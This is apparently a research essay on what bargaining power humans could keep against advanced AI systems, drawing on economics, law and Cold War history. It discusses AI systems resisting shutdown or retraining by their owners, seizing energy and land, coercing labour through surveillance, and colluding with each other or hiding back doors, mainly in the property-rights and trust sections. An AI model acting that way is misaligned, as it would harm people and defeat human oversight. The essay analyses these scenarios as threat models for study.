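Chip factories should give people more leverage than minerals do, because an AI system that seized a factory but lost its staff would have very little. Timothy Lee imagines everyone who works in the chip industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

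Cotra gives two reasons this advantage might not last. Companies will train AI on these skills because it is profitable, and a more capable system might work out the missing knowledge from textbooks and experiments. Companies have less reason to automate the many small suppliers behind a chip factory. A plant that makes one obscure valve might therefore keep its leverage longer than the factory that uses it, unless general-purpose robots could take over all such work at about the same time.

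Zaire's cobalt price boom lasted about three years. Workers at a chip factory could hope for a longer boom, because the factory would take far longer to replace than a cobalt magnet. But their boom would also give AI systems a strong reason to learn their jobs.

### Hands and skills

Lee estimates that tens of millions of workers would be needed because the remaining jobs would be so scattered. A robot might do 99% of the work at a copper mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there for the other 1%. The same is true of logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables.

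This position is weaker than it looks, because a worker who only follows instructions through an earpiece is easy to replace. If AI supplies the skill, billions of people could do the job and would compete for it. People who still knew something that AI did not could charge more. A union of all the workers at a remote mine might also do well, since replacements would take time to arrive.

How soon robots end the need for human labour depends on their cost as well as their ability. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* puts the price of a child-sized humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree at about $13,500, and Tesla's reported target for a full-sized one at $20,000. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, not counting repairs, electricity and the computing that controls it. Lee objects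 that a robot is not worth buying, however cheap, if it goes back to the factory every week with a broken elbow motor.

The robots would also have to be built in large numbers, and Lee expects it to take 10–20 years to get from a good prototype to the hundred million or more needed. Car factories already make about 90 million vehicles a year, and a reader's reply to the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* suggests that robot makers could reach a similar scale. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* asks whether, even with very capable AI, anyone would know which robots and machines to build in place of human labour.

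The closest Cold War parallel to robots replacing workers is the South Korean army in Vietnam, which lost much of its value to Washington as the Americans left the war. But a patron could expect to need soldiers again in another war, whereas the need for people to do a job would probably not return once robots could do it more cheaply.

### Why AI might still hire people

Some economists think people could go on selling their labour even if AI became better at everything. Their argument uses comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they would give up less other valuable work to do it than someone else would.

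Suppose an AI system has a limited number of machines, each made up of some computing power and a robot. In an hour, one machine can produce 20 chip designs or make 10 repairs, while a person can produce one design or make two repairs. The machine is 20 times as productive as the person at design and five times as productive at repairs.

Every repair the machine makes costs the system two designs. A repair costs the person only half a design. If the system pays the person one design per repair, both come out ahead:

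- The person makes two repairs in an hour and earns two designs, instead of the one design that he could have produced alone.
- The system saves 12 minutes of machine time, uses it to produce four designs and pays out two of them.

Trading at any rate between half a design and two designs per repair would leave both better off. This would hold even if the machine became a thousand times better at both jobs, because the person would still give up fewer designs per repair than the machine would.

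Economist Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, reposted 2026) applies comparative advantage to medicine. In its example, a given amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer. Even though a human doctor produces only $200 in an appointment, it is better to leave the patient to the human and use the computing for engineering. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains that this holds more generally because people are limited by time and AI by computing.

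Salib and Goldstein apply the argument to an AI that people do not control and whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Because there are infinitely many primes, the AI will always have a better use for its computing power than looking after its own servers. It might therefore hire people to look after them in exchange for something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

### How the wage can fall below the cost of living

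The two repairs a person makes in an hour would take a machine 12 minutes, so no system would pay more for them than a fifth of what an hour of machine time is worth. If food and housing cost $30 a day and people work ten hours a day, they need to earn $3 an hour.

| Value of an hour of machine time | Value of one design | Most a person can earn designing, per hour | Most a person can earn repairing, per hour | Enough to live on? |
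|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | $50 | $200 | Yes |
| $100 | $5 | $5 | $20 | Yes |
| $15 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $3 | Barely |
| $1 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.20 | No |

The person's abilities and the machine's don't change from row to row, and neither does the comparative advantage. In the last row the person still earns four times as much by repairing as by designing, but not enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no "iron law of economics" guarantees enough jobs or a wage above any particular level.

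So the wage depends on whether computing stays scarce. If factories made machines faster than people and AI systems found valuable uses for them, the value of machine time would fall towards the cost of building and powering another machine. Smith expects the opposite, because more AI would make society richer, and a richer society would spend more, raising the value of AI's best uses. That could happen, but only if the value of those uses grows faster than the supply of machines. As evidence that it might, Smith cites the cost of a chip factory, which has doubled about every four years.

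The table also assumes that living costs stay the same. If machines farmed and built houses, food and housing would become cheaper along with machine time, and even 20 cents an hour might be enough. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, develops this case. His long-run formula for the wage is:

W = A × CEU

- W is the wage.
- A is the value of a unit of computing.
- CEU is the computing needed to do the same work, which in the example is a fifth of a machine-hour per hour.

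Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy or food production. He finds that AI would eventually do some of every bottleneck task. People might keep other work, such as live performance, but their pay for it would also stay below the cost of the computing that could replace them. As computing grew, the share of income going to labour would fall to almost nothing.

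Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before advanced AI. If they were not, a group of workers could work on their own and produce what people had always produced. But he accepts that this argument fails if production also needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because the group would then have to compete with AI for it. He thinks AI would help increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage.

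Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that land and energy would eventually decide the matter. He treats advanced AI as an enormous increase in the number of workers and uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories, and W is land, which is fixed in supply. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If the number of workers rises a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6% of its old level. If capital also rises a thousandfold, the wage only halves, and doubling A would make up the loss.

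Barnett therefore expects wages to hold up, or even rise, while technology improves quickly. He doubts that this improvement can last forever, because even 1% annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what people need to survive, and a two in three chance that this will happen within 100 years.

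In the same example, a person who works ten hours a day saves the system two hours of machine time, but the person's food takes up land that the system could use for solar panels. The person eats about 100 watts of food energy. Crops turn perhaps 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity, so the land that feeds one person could supply around 2,000 watts. That is enough to run at least one of today's AI chips all day and night. If the system had a spare chip, it would gain much more from using the land this way than from the person's work.

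If chips were scarce, an AI system would have no spare chips to plug in, and the two hours of machine time would be worth paying for. Smith, Salib and Goldstein all accept that their arguments depend on chips being scarce. Salib and Goldstein write that if energy were the limit instead, an AI system would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Smith proposes a law limiting the land and energy data centres can use, which would work only while governments could enforce it.

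People who owned land could still profit from a shortage by renting it to AI systems for more than they spent on food. Barnett also notes that people could live on dividends or welfare payments after their wages collapsed. Much of this reasoning assumes that people own the machines. Smith states this assumption and lists AI systems that own themselves as a separate worry. In an economy run by rival AI systems, people might own no shares, and governments might be unable to collect taxes.

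Wages could fall suddenly. In Restrepo's model, if automation is limited by what AI knows how to do, workers with the last unautomated skills can earn a large premium until the day AI learns their last remaining task. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and AI. In one of its scenarios, workers who produce things lose their jobs as AI improves, while people who coordinate others find work in teams of AI systems. The wages of both groups fall.

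These writers disagree less than they seem to, since nearly all accept that people would have some comparative advantage. The optimistic essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* concedes that high wages are "not always and everywhere guaranteed". The pessimists' better argument is that land or energy will run short before computing does. It is unclear which will run short first, and the answer may change as factories learn to make chips more cheaply.

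### Buying or taking

All these calculations assume that an AI system has to pay. Ricardo, the economist who developed the theory of comparative advantage, compared how countries fare with and without trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this comparison applies only if each side can refuse to trade and be left alone. Horses never had that choice. Their population collapsed after cars arrived, although they were still relatively good at pulling things, because their owners had better uses for the land and labour that went into keeping them.

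The theory of comparative advantage shows that both sides do better with trade than with no contact, but not that the stronger side does better with trade than with robbery. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives an example in which trade saves a productive country one hour of work in 26 and a less productive one five hours in 50. He notes that European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the settlers than the trade. As *Comparative advantage and AI* notes, the settlers did trade, but Native Americans still lost their land.

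Yudkowsky also doubts that people could rely on an AI system sparing them just because doing so would take few resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that captured the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man can easily afford it, but he will not pay unless he wants something in return or cares about the person asking.

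The case for buying rather than seizing is that fighting destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between people and AI systems that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect to end up with 40% of the original resources, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them a little more than that. They could bargain over the 20% that the war would have destroyed.

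If AI became stronger and had a 95% chance of winning, the same calculation implies that the AI systems could expect 76% from a war and people could expect 4%. The two sides could still bargain over the 20% that war would destroy, so people might get as much as 24%, but a hard bargainer could hold them to just above 4%. If the systems could win without destroying much, there would be almost nothing to bargain over. Even a weak population would therefore have some leverage if it could ensure that defeating it destroyed a lot.

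Some assets would be harder for AI to seize than others. A field or a power line is fairly easy to repair, but a chip factory is not, and its workers could quickly ruin it or stay at home. It also depends on so many specialized suppliers that a war might stop production even if nobody attacked the factory. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could also set up a "dead hand" system, which would destroy things that AI valued if AI took over. The system would be a threat only as long as AI could not disable it, and an accident could set it off.

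AI systems might also force people to work. This usually takes many guards, which is one reason a patron could not easily run a hostile country's mines. But a system that directed workers through cameras and earpieces would already be watching everything they did, which might make forced labour cheaper than it has ever been, at least for simple tasks. Expert repairs would be harder to compel, because an engineer can do a bad job without anyone noticing.

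Competition between AI systems could give people a better reason to hope for payment. Suppose two systems are equally matched and human help would give either one a 60% chance of defeating the other. A system would have only a 40% chance if its rival got the help, so getting it instead is worth 20 points. That includes the value of denying the help to the rival, and either system might pay a good deal for it. A system that mistreated its workers would also risk losing them to its rival, much as the Soviet Union lost Egypt.

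Better robots would shrink this advantage. If human help moved the odds only to 51%, it would be worth two points instead of 20. The systems could also agree not to bid. A system could sometimes keep a mine from its rival without paying anyone. If it didn't need the mine itself, flooding it might be cheaper than paying the miners to refuse the rival.

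## Votes, information and approval as things people could offer rival AI systems

A signature on a lease is valuable only if courts, banks and police act on it, whereas a copper mine holds copper whatever people think of its owner. Rival AI systems might want legal authority, votes, private information, access to guarded places and public approval, which also depend on people's standing with other people. Offering these doesn't require physical strength or rare skills, so people could still do it after robots had taken over most physical work. But they could lose their value very quickly if AI systems could ignore the decisions of human institutions.

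### Signatures and votes

As long as human courts, governments and firms control most resources, an AI system outside human control needs people to act for it. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), the law professor Peter Salib said that banks probably aren't allowed to open accounts for AI systems. An AI system also cannot sue a customer who breaks a contract with it, and its owner may legally take whatever it has earned. A person could get round these obstacles by opening the account, renting the data centre or founding a company and letting the system run it.

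An AI system could buy an ordinary signature cheaply, because several billion adults can sign a lease and it needs only one of them. Officials could ask for more, because only a country's legislature can change its property law, and a single regulator may decide whether a power station opens. Such officials would be few enough to be worth paying, like temporary members of the UN Security Council.

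AI systems would stop paying for legal authority once they controlled the resources themselves. A court can order the return of a factory, but the order has little effect if the AI system controls the factory's machines, guards and power supply. UN votes have the same weakness, since they matter only while powerful states accept the result. Legal authority would also lose value if AI systems got legal standing of their own, because a system that can open a bank account does not need a person to open one for it. A legislature could sell this standing only once, unless it granted it for a fixed term and charged for each renewal, as governments did with military bases.

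People would give up more by letting AI systems vote than by letting them have bank accounts, because software can copy itself and AI voters could soon outnumber human ones. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right for AI systems to copy themselves without oversight, and leave open whether AI systems should vote. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants can rely on American contract law without voting in federal elections. Goldstein goes further in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which suggests that citizenship in existing countries, or a democratic state of their own, could make AI systems less likely to fight people.

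### Secrets and access

People could sell some information and access to AI systems only once and some repeatedly, as a Third World state could sell a captured weapon once but keep renting out a listening post. Someone who gives an AI system a working password has nothing left to sell, but a technician who unlocks a server room every week, or an official who reports what a government is planning, can keep charging.

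The people who built a system might have the most valuable information. AI companies keep training data, logs and test results, and a system that wanted to know whether a rival was honest might bargain for the records on that rival. This would work only while the systems could not easily examine each other or break into the companies' computers. The records would also go out of date if the rival retrained itself.

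People might also be useful to rival AI systems as inspectors. Goldstein's paper uses a standard model of war, in which fighting becomes more likely when two sides disagree about who would win. The paper is about war between people and AI, but AI abilities are hard to measure, so two AI systems could misjudge each other in the same way. Filan suggested to Salib that the Cold War's proxy wars may have helped to show who would win a bigger war. Salib agreed that good tests of AI abilities could do this more safely. Rival systems might pay for such tests if both trusted the testers, but people could sell this service only as long as they understood what they were testing.

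### Public approval

An AI system might want a scientist, a church or a government to say publicly that it could be trusted. This would be valuable if the system were competing for customers, permits or votes, and if enough people were still undecided. Cold War showcases also depended on undecided audiences. An endorser could keep some leverage after the deal by threatening to withdraw approval.

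People's approval of an AI system is worth little if others suspect the system forced or faked it. Since AI can already imitate a person's voice and writing, a recorded vote or a statement in person would be more convincing than a written testimonial. Once AI systems had no human customers, voters or officials to win over, human approval would matter only if other AI systems cared how people fared. Some writers think they would, because each system would want to know whether the others respected property, and their treatment of people would be evidence of that.

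### The case for letting AI systems trade

In the Virginia Law Review version of their article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. They aim to protect people, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

Under current law, an AI system belongs to a company. The company will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, so a system that expects this has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict with invented payoffs.

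| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave it alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful.

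A peace treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to punish the winner. Salib and Goldstein suggest small trades that a court can enforce, such as computing time for a new vaccine. In their example, an honest trade is worth 3 to each side. A buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 if there is no court, but only 2 if a court awards damages, so the buyer does better by being honest. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

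Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides value later trades as much as earlier ones, and say that dropping this assumption would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if the two sides are too impatient, no number of trades is enough. With these payoffs, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000 if each trade is worth over 0.06% less than the one before. At one trade a day, this is a discount of about 20% a year. A daily risk of 0.06% that the other side will stop trading has the same effect.

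The payoffs are invented, so the threshold is too. Still, trade can keep the peace only if both sides expect it to last. Salib told Filan that if both sides could foresee that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now. Rapid progress in robotics could make that easy to foresee.

Trade also does not remove the fear of attack. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, while they can still control AI systems without granting them. Giving up some control when they did not have to would show that people meant to cooperate.

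If AI systems could own property, courts could also fine them for breaking the law. A system that owns nothing and already expects its owner to delete it has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein would make a system's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence.

They accept that the plan works only for AI systems of middling power, because people can control weaker ones anyway and an overwhelmingly strong one would have no reason to trade. A system might also use its earnings to grow stronger, which would give it a much better chance of winning if it attacked. The duties are meant to prevent this, but courts would have to enforce them against a system that was becoming harder to control.

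The evidence cited for trade promoting peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less violence between them. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, neither group was about to become economically useless to the other.

Salib also told Filan that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead because trade is cheaper than war. Guatemala's history supports only part of this. In 1954 the CIA organized the overthrow of the country's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken land from an American company and whom Washington suspected of communist sympathies. The United States went on buying coffee, and it got a government it preferred without seizing the plantations.

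### Would AI systems respect people's property?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the property argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI systems could respect each other's property without respecting ours, much as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will steal from the neighbours. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and expect that people would soon hold the real power, whatever the law said. They doubt, too, that there would be several comparable AI systems, since one might get far enough ahead to control everything.

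Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that taking people's property would be risky for AI systems. Alaska's private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing. AI systems would have the same worry if people's property were taken. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi does not assume that AI would want to hire people, who could live on rent and dividends instead of wages.

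In Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host objected that AI systems could choose to take property only from those who did nothing useful. Assadi answered that each AI system would expect better ones to replace it eventually. It would then be useless but still own its savings, so it would not want to set that precedent.

Filan pointed out that people do not seem to reason this way about animals. By the same logic, people should stop killing pigs in case AI systems later treat humans the same way, yet most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. Assadi replied that pigs do not respect anyone's rights either, and that most people have never thought about the comparison. AI systems would certainly know that better systems were coming.

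American slavery is a harder case for Assadi. Slaveholders denied enslaved people any right to property for generations without losing confidence in their own property rights. Because the line was race, a slaveholder who grew old or poor was in no danger of crossing it. AI systems might draw a similar line between AI and people, and an obsolete system would then have nothing to fear from a precedent of denying people property rights. Assadi doubts that they would draw this line, since AI systems and people may work together in many mixed organizations, but thinks it becomes more likely if people deny AI any rights.

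Assadi also cites the Cherokee, whom the United States removed from their land in the 1830s despite its treaties with them. Breaking the treaties made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and made later wars more expensive. But the United States could bear these consequences, and white settlers went on buying and selling land with little fear that the government would take theirs.

Assadi thinks the worst historical cases occurred when a much stronger society suddenly met a weaker one and the two shared no legal system, as in Tasmania. A beach ice-cream seller is safe from Amazon partly because both are subject to the same law. So the argument depends on AI becoming powerful gradually, with many systems of different strengths already using human courts and markets. A runaway improvement in AI software could disrupt that gradual development, and Assadi put the chance of one at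 5–10%.

### Bidding for people or settling without them

Even if AI systems wanted something from people, they might agree on how to share it instead of bidding for it. In online debates about AI risk, some people compare rival AI systems to the European empires, which fought one another repeatedly yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and the Americas. A Native American leader would have been badly wrong to expect the rules that kept the peace among Europeans to protect native peoples too.

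History supports much of this comparison. For about sixty years the Iroquois Confederacy, an alliance of nations in what is now New York State, dealt with both the British and the French and received gifts and weapons. After the British conquered French Canada in 1760, their commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts to native nations, and several of them around the Great Lakes went to war in 1763. In its 1783 peace treaty with the United States, Britain gave up its claim to its native allies' land without mentioning them.

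Much the same happened to Pakistan and Somalia, whose payments fell when their patron's rival withdrew. The main difference is that the settlers wanted the land itself, so they gained by removing their former allies. The United States and the Soviet Union did not want to settle in Ethiopia or Egypt and usually needed a local government to work with. AI systems that wanted land for data centres and solar panels would be more like the settlers.

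In another comparison, the leader of a small country tries to play two industrial nations off against each other. The two nations communicate with each other much more easily than with the leader and soon see through the scheme. They use the leader's offers in their own negotiations and eventually exploit the country together. AI systems could do the same to people if they could agree in seconds on a deal that people would need weeks to understand.

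Cold War clients such as Nasser's Egypt often did better than this leader, partly because they had years to negotiate. The superpowers could communicate well enough and would have saved billions by agreeing not to outbid each other. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement that neither would seek advantage at the other's expense. Three years later their governments were arming opposite sides in Angola. A treaty on missile launchers signed on the same trip worked much better, because satellites could count launchers but could not detect secret payments.

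When the danger was great enough, the superpowers settled without their clients. In October 1962 Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba without consulting Castro, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Castro still obstructed the deal by refusing to let UN inspectors into Cuba. AI systems that feared destroying each other would have a similar reason to settle, and people might have less power than Castro did to obstruct them.

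### Whether AI systems could trust each other

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to check each other's promises far better than the superpowers could. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly build a third system to represent them all. People could not join such deals because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

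Assadi is less sure. Today's AI systems are neural networks whose workings are opaque even to themselves, so a system could share all its code and still not prove that it would keep a promise. If two systems built a third to enforce their agreement, either might hide a back door in it, and the weaker one might lack the skill to find it. AI systems would probably cooperate better than people do, but they would still have secrets and reasons to break their word.

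Rival AI systems might prefer human partners, because people have courts and a long record of enforcing contracts. AI systems plotting together to seize power would be breaking laws and lying, which would give them reason to doubt one another. Revolutionaries have often turned on each other after winning. A system that expected to lose out could warn people about the plot in exchange for protection and a share of resources.

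This has limits too. The plotters don't need to rely on promises if each keeps enough power to hurt the others afterwards. There may also be fewer rivals than there seem to be, because a company can run a huge number of copies of one AI model, and copies with the same goals have no reason to compete with each other. Eventually, people might be unable to judge which of two AI systems was telling the truth about the other.

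Goldstein adds that limits on war often depend on the two sides being alike. Two states can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians for an enemy to spare. This suggests that AI systems might find it easier to agree on limits with each other than with people.

People would be most attractive as partners early on, while AI systems could not yet verify each other's promises and human courts still controlled a lot of property.

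### Promises people would have to keep

To benefit from this period, people would have to be trustworthy. A system that exposed its rivals would have nothing to bargain with afterwards, much as Portugal had little leverage once the airlift to Israel was over. People would have to reward it anyway, or other systems would see that helping people went unrewarded.

Delivering first in a trade is also risky. Filan gave the example of people sending an AI system chips in return for removing a mole, and the system then using the chips to get better at fighting. Many small exchanges would limit what either side could lose on each one. People could offer protection from deletion or a share of future income instead of chips.

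Governments would also have to control the people and companies on their own side. President Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokee partly because it lacked the police to keep settlers off their land. Similarly, one company could ruin a promise made on everyone's behalf by deleting a protected AI system or taking its money. AI companies would have a strong reason to resist such promises, since they would no longer own everything their systems earned. Salib suggested that an AI system could owe its makers perhaps 15 or 20% of its revenue until their investors had earned a fixed return. A few individuals could promise an AI system money, but only governments could give it lasting legal rights.

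How much people would have to offer depends on what AI systems want. A system with modest wants might settle for a small fortune and safety from deletion. One that always wanted more might ask for a large share of everything people will ever own, and it would have little reason to believe them if they agreed. *Consider granting AIs freedom* warns that without rights for AIs, people would be in a permanent arms race to monitor and outwit ever more capable systems.

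The promises would also have to be hard to break, which would reduce people's leverage. If a government could cancel an AI system's property rights at any time, it could keep demanding good behaviour in return, but the system would have little reason to rely on those rights. If the government could never cancel them, the system could rely on them but would owe nothing more in return. A fixed term, like that of a Cold War base agreement, would be a compromise. Fixed terms worked for bases because most patrons left when a host refused to renew a lease.
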